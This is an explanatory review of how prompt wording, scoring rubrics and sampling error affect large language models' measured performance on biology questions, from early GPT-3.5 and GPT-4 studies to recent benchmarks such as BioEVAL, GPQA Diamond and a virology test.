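# How well large language models answer biology reasoning questions without special prompting, and where they fall short

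## What counts as a plain question, and what counts as special prompting?

Large language models are computer programs trained on very large collections of writing to produce text. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer them to the public as chat assistants (ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini). People with little training in biology now ask these assistants biology questions, usually without thinking about how to phrase them. Much of the published evidence on how well the models answer comes from researchers who chose their wording carefully. How far that evidence applies to an ordinary user depends on what the researchers typed.

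### What a model does with a prompt

A prompt is the input a person gives a model, usually text. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are short words or parts of words, and the model calculates how likely each possible next token is. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. Because the pick involves some chance, the same question can produce different answers. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, showed that this procedure is enough for many tasks the model wasn't specifically trained to do. The prompt describes the task, and the model carries it out "simply by predicting what comes next". Developers later added a round of training on human ratings of answers. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), this particularly improved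 performance on tasks stated without examples, which is how most people state them in a chat box.

A model rarely receives the user's question alone. Chat companies put their own instructions, called a system prompt, before it. Anthropic's *System prompts* confirms that the Claude website and apps do this at the start of every conversation. Those instructions do not apply to the API, the programming interface developers use to send questions directly to the model.

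*Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics* (Willison, 2026) compares successive versions of the Claude app's system prompt. The version for Claude Fable 5.1 tells the model to keep responses brief and to explain things only with a high-level summary unless the person requests depth. Someone who asks the app how a gene works may therefore get a shorter answer than a researcher who sends the same words through the API. Outsiders can't fully check what the app adds, because Anthropic publishes one version of the core prompt but also uses others, for example when web search is on. According to OpenAI's *Prompt engineering* guide, the application developer's instructions take priority over the end user's when the two conflict.

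A plain prompt is a question typed as an ordinary user would type it, with no role, examples, reasoning instructions or hints added. This definition covers only what the user types.

### Kinds of prompt

*The Prompt Report* (Schulhoff, Ilie and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 1,565 papers on prompting and defined the terms used in them. The core of a prompt is its directive, the instruction or question itself. A prompt may also contain examples, a role, instructions about format or style, and additional information. Prompt engineering is the repeated process of trying a prompt, measuring the result and revising the prompt. An engineered prompt contains wording added to improve the answer. Researchers often add such wording to find out how well a model can perform at its best, an effort they call elicitation.

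A question from introductory genetics can illustrate the difference. A promoter is a stretch of DNA next to a gene. RNA polymerase, the enzyme that copies genes into RNA, attaches there with the help of other proteins. If a mutation in the promoter stops the enzyme from attaching, the cell makes no RNA copy of the gene and therefore none of its protein, even though the gene's coding sequence is intact.

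| Version | What the user types |
|---|---|
| Plain prompt | Why can a mutation in a promoter turn off a gene if the gene itself hasn't changed? |
| Engineered prompt | You are a molecular biologist who teaches first-year students. In about 150 words, explain why a mutation in a promoter can turn off a gene if the gene itself hasn't changed. Reason step by step and check your reasoning before you give the answer. |
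| Plain question with a hint | Why can a mutation in a promoter turn off a gene if the gene itself hasn't changed? Think about where RNA polymerase has to attach. |

The engineered prompt adds a role, a length and a reasoning procedure but no biology, while the hint gives half of the answer. A good score with hints is therefore weak evidence of what a user would get without them. The two kinds of prompting can be hard to tell apart. "Trace the path from DNA to RNA to protein" looks like a reasoning instruction, but it also points to where the process fails, and a biologist could easily add it without noticing that it is a hint.

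All three versions in the table are zero-shot, because none of them shows the model a worked example. Brown and colleagues defined the term this way and contrasted it with one-shot prompts, which contain one example, and few-shot prompts, which typically contained 10 to 100 in their tests. A few-shot version of the promoter question would begin with several other genetics questions and their answers. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, GPT-3 scored 64.3% zero-shot, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with several. Examples can help by showing what sort of answer the asker wants. Brown and colleagues called the zero-shot setting "unfairly hard" in some cases because even a person would not know this without an example. Someone asked to make a table of world records for the 200-meter dash, for instance, would not know what to put in it.

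"Zero-shot" and "plain" are easy to confuse, but a paper can correctly report a result as zero-shot even when the prompt contains half a page of roles and rules.

Chain-of-thought prompts ask for intermediate reasoning before the final answer. According to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), the prompt can either include worked examples with their reasoning written out or end with a phrase such as "Let's think step by step". This can help because the model calculates each new token from all the text before it, so it can use the intermediate results it has already written. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (Romanov and Niederer, 2025), a guide for life scientists, gives an example with a calculation about droplets in a microfluidic device. Without the added phrase, Claude Haiku 3.5 used the wrong channel width, mishandled the units and answered 62,500 droplets per second.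 With "Think step by step", it gave the correct answer of about 130. This is one problem on one small model, and Romanov and Niederer had trouble finding a model that would show the contrast, because by late 2025 most models reasoned without being asked.

Such models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering, are called reasoning models. Willison's *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* described the first of them as a specialized extension of chain-of-thought prompting. Users often cannot turn off reasoning in the strongest current models. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* states that thinking is always on in Claude Fable 5.2, and OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* lists no setting without reasoning for GPT-6 Astra.

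This changes what a plain prompt measures. In 2022 a plain prompt usually got an immediate answer, and skilled users added a request for a chain of thought. The same prompt now triggers a chain of thought by default. Anthropic warns that several of its models may decline a prompt that asks them to write out their reasoning. OpenAI gave similar advice for its earlier reasoning models. The Decoder's *Boomer prompts don't work with its new reasoning models, OpenAI says* reproduces OpenAI's sample of a good scientific prompt, which asks for three compounds worth investigating as antibiotics and the reasons for considering them, without assigning a role or giving examples.

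### Wording, information and effort

One prompt may get a better answer than another because of its wording, the information it supplies, or the effort and tools the model uses. Studies of prompting do not always separate these causes.

A change of wording rephrases the request or adds a role or a format. Supplying information gives the model something it might not otherwise have had, such as the hint about RNA polymerase or, on a larger scale, a pasted laboratory report or research article. OpenAI recommends adding such material when the answer depends on data outside the model's training. Effort is how much reasoning the model does before it answers, and developers can set it separately from the prompt. For GPT-6.1 Sol, OpenAI offers five levels from "low" to "max", with "medium" as the default. Tools include web search, which lets the model look up a fact instead of relying on its training.

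A model's effort can vary even when the prompt stays the same. Romanov and Niederer gave ChatGPT-5 an unnumbered list of references and asked how many there were. In one conversation the model worked for less than five seconds and answered 77. In a new conversation it took about 400 seconds and gave the correct count. They now advise users to write "think hard" in the prompt, which uses wording to control effort. How well this works depends on the model. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Fable 5.2 at medium effort and above, telling the model to answer without deliberating did not stop it from thinking. A fair comparison of a plain and an engineered prompt should therefore use the same effort setting and tools for both, and report them.

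### Recall, mechanism and data

A recall question asks for a stored fact, such as which enzyme copies a gene into RNA. A mechanism question, such as the promoter question, asks how a cause leads to an effect through a series of steps.

A data question gives results and asks what they mean. Suppose a researcher attaches a promoter to the gene for luciferase, an enzyme that makes cells glow. Cells with the normal promoter give 1,000 units of light, cells with the mutated promoter give 50, and cells with no promoter give 45. How much of its activity has the mutated promoter kept? Subtracting the background of 45 units from both readings leaves 5 out of 955, or about 0.5%, not the 5% you get by dividing 50 by 1,000. A careful reader would add that a difference of 5 units may be noise unless the researcher repeated the measurement.

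These labels describe the question, and a model may reach the answer in another way. The promoter question is standard textbook material, so a model can answer it correctly by repeating an explanation from its training data. Brown and colleagues treated this as a problem in 2020 because the content of published tests is often on the web. Changing the case can make recall less useful. For example, the question could ask about a promoter mutation that makes a gene more active by destroying the site where a repressor (a protein that blocks copying) attaches. A model that can only repeat the standard explanation would be more likely to fail here, although this example is also in many textbooks.

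### How researchers score the answers

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring method, used to compare models. Multiple choice is the simplest format to score because a program can check the chosen letter. For the promoter question, the options might be that (A) the protein folds incorrectly, (B) RNA polymerase cannot attach, (C) the cell loses the gene when it divides, or (D) the ribosome misreads the RNA. Because the correct answer is among the options, a model can reach it by elimination or luck. If a model can work out 60% of the questions and guesses blindly among four options on the rest, it will score about 70%, because about a quarter of the guesses will be right.

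An open-ended question has no answer options, which makes the test closer to what users do, but someone has to grade the response. The grader compares a short answer, such as a number or the name of an enzyme, with a reference answer. Explanations are harder to grade this way, so researchers often use a rubric, a list of criteria that are each worth points. A rubric for the promoter question could give one point each for stating that RNA polymerase attaches at the promoter, that the mutation can prevent this, that the cell then makes no RNA copy, and that the protein is missing although the coding sequence is intact. An answer with three of these four points would score 0.75, even though the same reasoning could earn full marks on a multiple-choice version.

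Rubrics reward completeness, so a correct two-sentence reply can lose points for leaving out a step the user did not need. An instruction about length, whether from the user or a system prompt, can therefore change the score even when the model is able to explain just as much.

### Who writes the question

A specialist usually writes the test question in any format, including zero-shot. An exam item on promoters might read: "A patient with anemia is homozygous for a single-base change in the TATA box of the beta-globin gene. Sequencing shows no change in the coding sequence or at the splice sites. Explain the low level of beta-globin messenger RNA." The specialist has already done much of the diagnostic work by naming the gene and the part of the promoter, ruling out the main competing explanations, and locating the problem at the RNA stage, before any protein is made.

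A patient with the same mutation might type, "doctor says theres a mutation next to my gene but the gene is normal, so why am i anemic". This message leaves out the name of the gene, the word "promoter" and the RNA measurement, so a model has to make assumptions or ask for the missing details. Romanov and Niederer point out that models typically don't ask. They also cite an experiment by Laban and colleagues (2025), in which a measure combining ability and reliability was 90% for fully specified prompts and 65% when the researchers split the same content into several incomplete messages. That experiment did not test biology questions, and it changed the number of messages as well as their completeness, so the 25-point drop only roughly indicates how much vague questions lower performance. Only studies in which novices write their own questions can measure the effect directly.

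### How precise is a score?

A benchmark contains a sample of the questions that somebody could have asked, so its score carries sampling error. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error for questions marked right or wrong as

√(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions. For a model that answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, this is √(0.8 × 0.2/100) = 0.04, or 4 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, in this case from about 72% to 88%. Halving the error requires four times as many questions.

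The uncertainty is larger for a difference between two scores. If a plain and an engineered prompt each have a standard error of 4 points and are tested on separate sets of questions, the standard error of the difference is √(4² + 4²), or about 5.7 points. A gain of less than about 11 points could then be due to chance. Miller recommends giving both conditions the same questions and analyzing the difference question by question. If the two sets of results have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error falls to 4 points and the threshold to about 8. Many biology benchmarks are small enough for this to matter.

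The standard error formula assumes that questions are independent, but questions about the same experiment are not, because a model that misinterprets the experiment will probably miss several of them. For DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times what the simple formula gives. The formula also fails near a perfect score. It gives a standard error of zero for a model that answers all of 50 questions correctly, yet a model that misses 6% of such questions would still get all 50 right about one time in twenty.

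The format of a prompt can change a model's score in ways that sampling error does not capture. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, gave models the multiple-choice test MMLU with a few worked examples and varied only the character separating the examples. The score of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, ranged from 33% with a question mark to 79% with an "@" sign. Adding a thousand questions would have narrowed the error bars around each score but would not have reduced the gap between them.

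## What did the first tests of plain and engineered prompts in biology find?

Two early studies of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the OpenAI models behind ChatGPT in 2023, appear to contradict each other. In *Evaluating the Potential of Leading Large Language Models in Reasoning Biology Questions*, Gong, Holmes and colleagues (2023) gave five models a multiple-choice exam under five differently worded prompts, and GPT-4 got almost the same questions right each time. In *Survey on Reasoning Capabilities and Accessibility of Large Language Models*, Ackerman (2024) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 open-ended questions, and an engineered prompt nearly tripled GPT-4's score. Later models do far better on biology tests, according to *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (Justen, 2025), which covered systems released up to April 2025. The early studies are still useful because their results depended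 heavily on what the researchers asked for and how they graded it.

### Five wordings of one exam

Gong and colleagues wrote 108 multiple-choice questions meant to be challenging without relying on obscure facts, and two biology professors reviewed them. Fifty-nine questions covered fundamental molecular biology, such as how cells copy DNA and regulate genes. Another 17 covered common laboratory techniques, 15 covered metabolic engineering (altering a microbe's metabolism to make a useful product), and 17 covered synthetic biology, which includes designing genes that switch one another on and off.

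The researchers tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2, Anthropic's Claude 2 and SenseNova, a model from the Chinese company SenseTime. They gave each model the exam five times, with a different prompt each time. One prompt was framed as coming from a researcher "trying to figure out how intelligent you are". In another, they told the model to answer like a resident in training for a biology exam. All five prompts required a single-letter answer with no explanation.

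None of the five prompts was plain, since each included instructions about the answer. But apart from the role of the resident, they contained little that would count as engineering. Gong and colleagues varied the phrasing to average out its effects and did not compare the prompts with one another.

GPT-4 scored 90 on average, and the other four models averaged between 70 and 80. The paper does not state whether these are percentages or numbers of questions, but they must be percentages, because GPT-4 also scored "100 mean points" on metabolic engineering, which had only 15 questions. GPT-4 therefore answered about 97 of the 108 questions correctly, not 90 (83%), as Ackerman read the score. The standard deviations also fit percentages. If each answer counts as 1 or 0, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of correct answers. For p = 0.90 this gives 0.30, the figure in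 the paper, while 90 out of 108 would give 0.37. The formula also fits GPT-3.5 (an average of 80 and a standard deviation of 0.40) and Claude 2 (79 and 0.41).

If GPT-4's low standard deviation follows from its average score alone, it contains no information about consistency across prompts. A model that missed a different 10% of the questions in every trial would have the same standard deviation. Gong and colleagues nevertheless presented the figure as a sign of consistency, and Ackerman repeated the point.

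The exam was probably easier than most of its kind. GPT-3.5 scored 80% on it and GPT-4 scored 90%. Cheverko, Mavrych and colleagues (2026), in *The performance of ChatGPT and other large language models on multiple‐choice questions*, pooled 41 studies of biomedical questions asked zero-shot and found that GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 averaged 59% and GPT-4 averaged 82%. On this exam, GPT-4 scored 100% on metabolic engineering, 92% on synthetic biology and about 88% on the other two groups combined. Gong and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 was especially good at reasoning in the two engineering fields. That is hard to establish with only 15 metabolic engineering questions, because a model that misses 18% of such questions would still get all 15 right about one time in twenty.

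### How often the answers changed

Better evidence on consistency comes from a correlation that Holmes, Liu and colleagues (2023) had defined for an earlier exam in *Evaluating Large Language Models on a Highly-specialized Topic, Radiation Oncology Physics*. To calculate it, you mark each question 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, correlate the marks for each pair of trials and average the results. A value of 1 means the model got exactly the same questions right every time, and 0 means its successes in one trial were unrelated to those in another. GPT-4's correlation was 0.87, and the other models' ranged from 0.57 to 0.67.

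It helps to convert these values into numbers of questions. If two trials have the same share of correct answers p and a correlation r, the share of questions that the model gets right in one trial and wrong in the other is

2p(1 − p)(1 − r)

For GPT-4 this is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.13, or 2.3%, which is two or three questions out of 108. For a model that scores 80% with a correlation of 0.6, it is 12.8%, or about 14 questions.

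Even these changes may not be due to the wording. A model can answer the same prompt differently by chance, and Gong and colleagues could not separate the two causes because they gave each model each wording only once. In *Large Language Models in Biochemistry Education* (2025), GPT-4 answered the same 200 multiple-choice questions five times and averaged 85.1%, and between 5.5% and 8.5% of its answers differed from those in earlier attempts. Some of these changes were probably from one wrong answer to another, which would not affect the score, and the questions were different from those in the 2023 exam. Still, there is no sign that rewording the prompt affected GPT-4 more than asking again would have.

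If anything, GPT-4's consistency suggests that prompt engineering matters little, at least for prompts as similar as these. Gong and colleagues nevertheless wrote that this consistency underscored "the importance of prompt engineering".

The five prompts' shared ban on explanations may have mattered more than their differences, because it kept the model from working through a question in writing before it chose a letter. Holmes and colleagues tested the effect of this restriction with 100 questions on the physics of radiation therapy. When they told GPT-4 to explain first and then answer, its score rose by 5 points and exceeded all five of its earlier scores. They also made the exam harder by replacing every correct option with "None of the above choices is the correct answer." On that version, GPT-4 got none of the 17 calculation questions right when it answered immediately, but 65% when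 it explained first.

### Fifty open-ended questions

Ackerman was at the University of Georgia, as were many of the earlier study's researchers. He wanted to know whether an average user, who he assumed would not know how to engineer a prompt, would notice the improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. He reasoned that if prompt engineering made less difference to GPT-4 than to GPT-3.5, the newer model was more accessible.

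He used 50 open-ended questions and wrote 25 of them himself. Twenty of these asked the model to describe complex biological processes or to find creative solutions to hypothetical problems, and five concerned ethics. GPT-4 generated the other 25, which tested general knowledge of biology.

Each model received the full list of questions in a single message, once after a simple prompt and once after an engineered one. The simple prompt told it to answer "as if asked individually by a user, without any further context". The engineered prompt told it to act as a resident in training for a biology exam and to answer each question with "a full paragraph, giving a detailed response" that would earn a good grade.

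Ackerman graded each answer from 0 to 3. The first point was for correctness, the second for depth and the third for how easy the answer was to interpret.

Answers could score one point each for correctness, depth and readability, in that order, and each point depended on the one before it. An incorrect answer therefore scored 0 however detailed it was. A model might, for example, answer the promoter question with "Because RNA polymerase can no longer attach to the promoter." This is correct and easy to read, but if the grader considered it too thin, it would score only 1 out of 3.

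With 50 questions, the maximum total was 150.

| Model and prompt | Correctness | Depth | Readability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, simple | 29 | 4 | 0 | 33 |
| GPT-3.5, engineered | 45 | 41 | 21 | 107 |
| Gain for GPT-3.5 | 16 | 37 | 21 | 74 |
| GPT-4, simple | 34 | 6 | 2 | 42 |
| GPT-4, engineered | 49 | 44 | 27 | 120 |
| Gain for GPT-4 | 15 | 38 | 25 | 78 |

With the engineered prompt, the share of correct answers rose from 58% to 90% for GPT-3.5 and from 68% to 98% for GPT-4. Ackerman had predicted a gain of 20 to 30 percentage points for each model. He concluded that prompt engineering was still very important.

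### Where the extra points came from

Only 15 of GPT-4's 78 extra points, about a fifth, were for correctness, while 38 were for depth and 25 for readability. GPT-3.5's extra points were split almost the same way, with 16 for correctness, 37 for depth and 21 for readability.

This split doesn't fully separate the causes because the points depend on one another, and an answer that changes from wrong to right can gain three at once. With the simple prompt, GPT-4 earned 42 points from 34 correct answers, or 1.24 per correct answer. With the engineered prompt, it earned 120 points from 49 correct answers, or 2.45 each. If the engineered prompt had only increased the number of correct answers, the total would have risen to about 61. If it had only made the original 34 correct answers deeper and more readable, the total would have risen to about 83, so more than half of the gain could have occurred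 without any more correct answers.

The dependence also makes the readability scores hard to interpret. GPT-3.5 scored 0 with the simple prompt, but only four of its answers had enough depth to be eligible for the readability point. GPT-4 earned two points from six eligible answers. Ackerman used this difference, 0% against 33%, as part of his evidence that GPT-4 was more accessible. If two of these ten answers are readable, there is a one-in-three chance that both are GPT-4's even if the models are equally good. His other evidence was also weak, because the engineered prompt raised correctness by 16 questions for GPT-3.5 and 15 for GPT-4, and GPT-4 gained more total points from it.

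### Does the gain show that prompting matters?

The main problem is that the engineered prompt asked for what the rubric rewarded. Ackerman acknowledged that it "covers every section of the scoring rubric". He did not show the models the rubric because he assumed that doing so would have much the same effect as engineering the prompt. But the engineered prompt's request for a detailed paragraph already revealed the criterion for depth. The simple prompt contained no such request, so a model that gave short, correct answers followed the prompt but lost up to two-thirds of the marks for lack of depth.

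Even the correctness point may partly reflect length. Ackerman wrote that an answer could lose all of its points for containing too little relevant information, but at most one for containing too much irrelevant information. A brief answer that covered only one part of an open-ended question with several parts might therefore have scored 0 without containing an error.

The simple prompt was also an instruction, and its phrase "without any further context" was ambiguous. Ackerman presumably meant that the imaginary user had supplied no context, but a model could also read it as a request to leave context out of the answers. If GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 read it that way, the test compared a prompt that asked for detail with one that discouraged it, whereas a user who just types a question does neither.

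Users also don't normally type 50 questions at once. GPT-4 stopped after every three or four answers until Ackerman told it to continue, and GPT-3.5 drifted away from the list around question 47, so he had to supply the questions again. Wang, Kodner and Rambow (2024), in *Exploring the Zero-Shot Capabilities of LLMs Handling Multiple Problems at once*, measured how such batches affect accuracy. Across seven models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, accuracy on simple classification tasks was 75.5% for single problems and 72.3% for batches. The models did worse than expected when a batch mixed reasoning problems from different sources, which is closer to a list of varied biology questions. Those tasks had short answers, however, so we can't tell from them whether a long list makes a model's explanations shorter. It probably does, and asking for a full paragraph per question probably counteracts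 this. If so, the engineered prompt would help much less with a question asked on its own.

Asking the questions in a single message also weakens the statistics. If the 50 answers were independent, the standard error of GPT-4's 30-point gain in accuracy would be about 7 points, and chance would be unlikely to explain the gain. But a model that begins a list with one-sentence answers will probably continue in that style, so the depth scores of 6 and 44 may reflect one choice of style per prompt more than 50 separate results. Ackerman also reported only one set of answers for each combination of model and prompt.

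He also graded the answers alone, after sorting them by model and prompt. *The impact of blinding on trial results* (2023), a review of clinical trials, found some evidence that assessors who know which treatment a patient received overestimate its benefits. Hiding the prompts would have been difficult because a full paragraph is easy to recognize. Still, his grades did not simply follow his expectations, since he had predicted at least 209 points out of 300 for GPT-4 and at most 88 for GPT-3.5 but gave them 162 and 140. He shared the answers with his scores and brief justifications, so another biologist could regrade them.

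GPT-4 wrote half the questions. This matters less for the comparison of prompts, since both prompts were used with the same questions, but it could distort the comparison of models. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) found in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* that tests written by a model tend to favor that model, although their evidence came mainly from translation. GPT-4 led by only five correct answers with the simple prompt and four with the engineered one.

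In this setup, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could give much fuller answers than they gave by default, and asking for detail was enough to get them. The engineered prompt probably also produced more correct answers, since the gain was large and appeared in both models. However, the true size of the gain is uncertain, and the experiment does not show which part of the prompt caused it.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

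Ackerman noticed that his result did not match the earlier one and attributed the difference to the questions and the scoring. He argued that GPT-4 is more consistent when a question has a definite answer and struggles disproportionately with open-ended reasoning. He is right about the scoring, because a multiple-choice answer cannot earn marks for depth or readability, which made up 63 of GPT-4's 78 extra points. His claim that GPT-4 struggled is harder to accept, since it answered 49 of the 50 open-ended questions correctly with the engineered prompt.

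More importantly, Gong and colleagues changed the phrasing of their prompts but always asked for the same kind of answer, while Ackerman changed the kind of answer he asked for. Both studies gave the model the role of a resident in training for a biology exam, in nearly identical words, but Gong's prompt then told it to give only a letter and Ackerman's asked for a full paragraph. GPT-4 did about equally well on the multiple-choice exam with and without this role, so the request for detail is more likely than the role to have caused the later gain.

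The 30-point rise in GPT-4's accuracy has no counterpart in the multiple-choice results. Writing a paragraph may have helped the model work out some answers, as explaining first did in the physics exam. But the gain in physics was only 5 points, so brevity, batching and lenient grading may account for much of the rest.

A better-controlled study casts doubt on the idea that open-ended questions are especially sensitive to prompts. In *The model student*, Stribling, Xia and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 nine graduate biomedical exams from the University of Florida. Most questions required a written answer of a quarter to half a page. On seven exams, the instructors graded GPT-4's answers alongside their students' without knowing which were which. GPT-4 matched or exceeded the student average on seven of the nine exams.

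GPT-4 took eight of the exams with both a minimal prompt and one that told it to act as an expert and gave extensive instructions on length and format. The scores did not differ significantly (p = 1.0), but eight exams are too few to rule out a modest effect. On the genomics exam, both sets of answers initially received 100%, and then the instructor flagged them as plagiarism because they were so similar. Stribling and colleagues pointed out that the questions were in a specialist's wording, which may itself have prompted expert answers.

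The minimal prompt may have done so well in this study because both prompts indicated roughly how long each answer should be. Where an exam question did not specify a length, the researchers added a note based on the space left for the answer on the form. When they had GPT-4 shorten its answers to about 65% of their original length, its scores fell by about 13% in two courses, and the instructors noted missing details. In a third course, where the original answers were especially wordy, the shorter version scored slightly higher.

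Length and detail thus affected the grades of written answers more clearly than giving the model an expert role did. Engineered prompts also seem to have helped less as models improved. *Impact of Prompt Engineering on the Performance of ChatGPT Variants* (2025) found that, on medical exams, they helped GPT-3.5 on most sets of questions, GPT-4 slightly, and the reasoning model o1 little or not at all.

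## How well do current models answer plainly worded biology questions?

The best models tested in studies published in 2026 answer about nine in ten multiple-choice biology questions correctly, with little help from the prompt. On one set of difficult virology questions, the top model scores almost three times as high as human experts. But none of the main tests used a fully plain prompt, and specialists wrote the questions. Some questions also had flaws, which can make a model look better or worse than it is.

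### Questions from 22 bioengineering groups

The broadest recent test, *BioEVAL* (2026), covers bioengineering, which applies engineering methods to living systems. Ye, Chandran Suja and colleagues collected 608 items from 22 research groups in North America, Europe and Asia. The items were 380 four-option multiple-choice questions, 218 tasks that involved writing the abstract of a research article, and 10 questions about an image, such as a photograph of cells. The team tested 21 models between November 2025 and February 2026.

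The model received each multiple-choice question separately, without example answers, web search or other tools. The prompt briefly assigned it an expert role and told it to reply with a single letter. This is light prompt engineering, and a similar role made little difference to GPT-4's multiple-choice score in the 2023 exam.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, at 90% on the 359 questions that Ye and colleagues kept after an audit. Several other models scored above 85%. GPT-oss-20B, which is small enough to run on a home computer with a good graphics card, reached 85%. Stronger models have appeared since, so today's best would probably score above 90%, although the team declines to extrapolate.

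The team calls the questions "PhD-level" because PhD students, postdoctoral researchers and professors wrote them. No people took the test, so the label isn't based on how biologists score.

Ye and colleagues classed 195 of the 359 questions as conceptual and 164 as experimental, and almost all models did worse on the experimental ones. One conceptual question asks for the main risk of using induced pluripotent stem cells in the body. These are adult cells reprogrammed so they can turn into many kinds of tissue, and the main risk is that they form tumors called teratomas. An experimental question asks which of four methods cannot produce such cells. The answer is growing cells on Matrigel, a gel that serves only as a surface. A model could answer either question from memory, so the comparison is only a rough test of experimental reasoning.

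Scores differed widely between subfields. Several models got all or nearly all of the questions right in diagnostics, neuroengineering and immunoengineering. In biomaterials, drug delivery, and genetics and synthetic biology, many models scored below 70%, though the 21 models included some very small ones. These gaps are hard to interpret because an average subfield has only about 30 questions, which gives a standard error of about 7 percentage points for a score of 80%, and because a few laboratories wrote all the questions in each subfield. GPT-4 did well on synthetic biology in the 2023 exam, and models are unlikely to have become worse at the subject since, so the newer questions are probably harder or less clear.

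The strongest models also tended to miss the same questions. When Ye and colleagues combined the three best models' answers by vote, the score was 90.0%, no better than Gemini 2.5 Pro alone. Combining the seven best brought it to 91.1%. Checking one chatbot's answer with another may therefore catch fewer mistakes than people expect.

### What a similarity score of 0.72 means

For the abstract-writing task, each model received the text of an article without its abstract, cut off at about 50,000 tokens. The prompt told it to write a publication-ready abstract of 150 to 250 words as "a leading scientist" in the field. A program then compared the result with the authors' own abstract, sentence by sentence. It calculated

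score = 2cp/(c + p) × (1 − k)

where c measures how closely the model's sentences cover those of the authors, p measures how closely each of the model's sentences matches something the authors wrote, and k is the average estimated probability that matched sentences contradict each other.

The best average in any subfield was 0.72, which does not mean that 72% of the content was correct. For comparison, Ye and colleagues scored the articles' original abstracts against one another. The average was 0.22 for abstracts from different subfields, 0.30 for those from the same subfield, and 0.43 for those on the same research question. The best models clearly captured more than the general topic.

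The score doesn't reliably show whether the models got the findings right, because it is largely insensitive to numbers and to the direction of an effect. An invented claim counts as neutral unless it contradicts the original. GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, two small models that were not among the leaders in multiple choice, scored highest on this measure, which is another reason not to treat it as a measure of scientific understanding.

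On the image questions, four models each got 8 of 10 right. Some of the smallest models matched or beat much larger ones, which is typical when a test has so few questions.

### GPQA and its 19 biology questions

AI companies have often reported scores on GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A). Specialists wrote its four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry to be hard to answer with a web search. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) summarizes human results on the 448-question main set. Skilled non-experts got 34% right after spending more than 30 minutes per question on average with full web access. People who had or were working toward a PhD in the relevant field scored 65%, or 74% after discounting errors they recognized in retrospect.

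Most reported scores are for GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. The test's creators looked for questions for this subset that both expert reviewers had answered correctly and most non-experts had answered incorrectly. *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025) gives an expert score of 81.3% on it. That figure is a poor guide to how new experts would do, because the creators chose the questions partly by how the experts had answered them.

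GPT-4 scored 39% on GPQA Diamond when the test came out in 2023. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, later ran the test and measured 84.5% for GPT-5, 84.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 87% for Grok 4. The companies' own figures for these and four other models did not differ significantly from Epoch AI's. In June 2026, Claude Mythos 5 reached 94.1% at its highest effort setting. Mythos is the same model as Anthropic's Claude Fable, but has looser safeguards and is open only to approved users. Scores are now so close to the maximum that the test can hardly distinguish the leading models, which researchers call saturation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Mythos 5.1, has no section on GPQA.

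A high GPQA Diamond score is very weak evidence that a model is good at biology, because few of the questions are about biology. According to *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks*, only 19 of the 198 questions are biology, while 93 are chemistry and 86 are physics. A model could get every biology question wrong and still score 90%. A model that scores 94.1% misses about 12 questions, so its biology score could be anywhere from 37% (7 out of 19), if all 12 were in biology, to 100%, if none were.

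Such an extreme split is unlikely, but the subjects can differ a lot. The same paper found that the reasoning models of early 2025 scored more than 25 percentage points higher in physics than in biology or chemistry. It suggested that physics problems often break down into simple mathematical steps, while the other two subjects depend more on knowledge of the field.

Even a separate biology score would be very uncertain. Suppose a model gets 17 of the 19 questions right, or 89%. Wilson's method, which is more reliable than the usual formula this close to a perfect score, gives a 95% confidence interval of 69% to 97%. The table applies this method to several scores, assuming the questions are independent.

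| Test | Questions | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioEVAL, multiple choice | 359 | 90% | 86–93% |
| GPQA Diamond, all subjects | 198 | 94% | 90–97% |
| GPQA Diamond, biology only (invented score) | 19 | 89% | 69–97% |
| BioEVAL, images | 10 | 80% | 49–94% |

Running the test repeatedly averages out chance variation in a model's answers, but it does not add biology questions. A test would need 225 biology questions to bring the standard error of a 90% score down to 2 points, which is more questions than Diamond has in total.

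### Virology questions that most experts miss

The clearest comparison between current models and human experts comes from the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. Because this knowledge could be misused, evaluators use the test to assess risk as well as ability. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (December 2026) gives OpenAI's newest flagship model a score of about 61%, compared with an expert baseline of 21.6%. Claude Opus 5.5 scored about the same as OpenAI's model.

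The 61% reflects what the model knows, which may be more than a member of the public can get from it. SecureBio, an organization that tests models for biological risks, used a version with the separate biological safety filters off and excluded questions the model refused. OpenAI also suggested ways to get the model's best performance, although SecureBio chose its own methods. The result is therefore closer to elicitation than to what an ordinary user would get by asking a plain question.

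The comparison with human experts also needs some care. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), each expert behind the baseline for a related test, on human pathogens, answered only a subset of the questions, chosen to match that expert. A model has to answer all of them. But the gap in virology is almost 40 points, so a difference of this kind would hardly change the conclusion.

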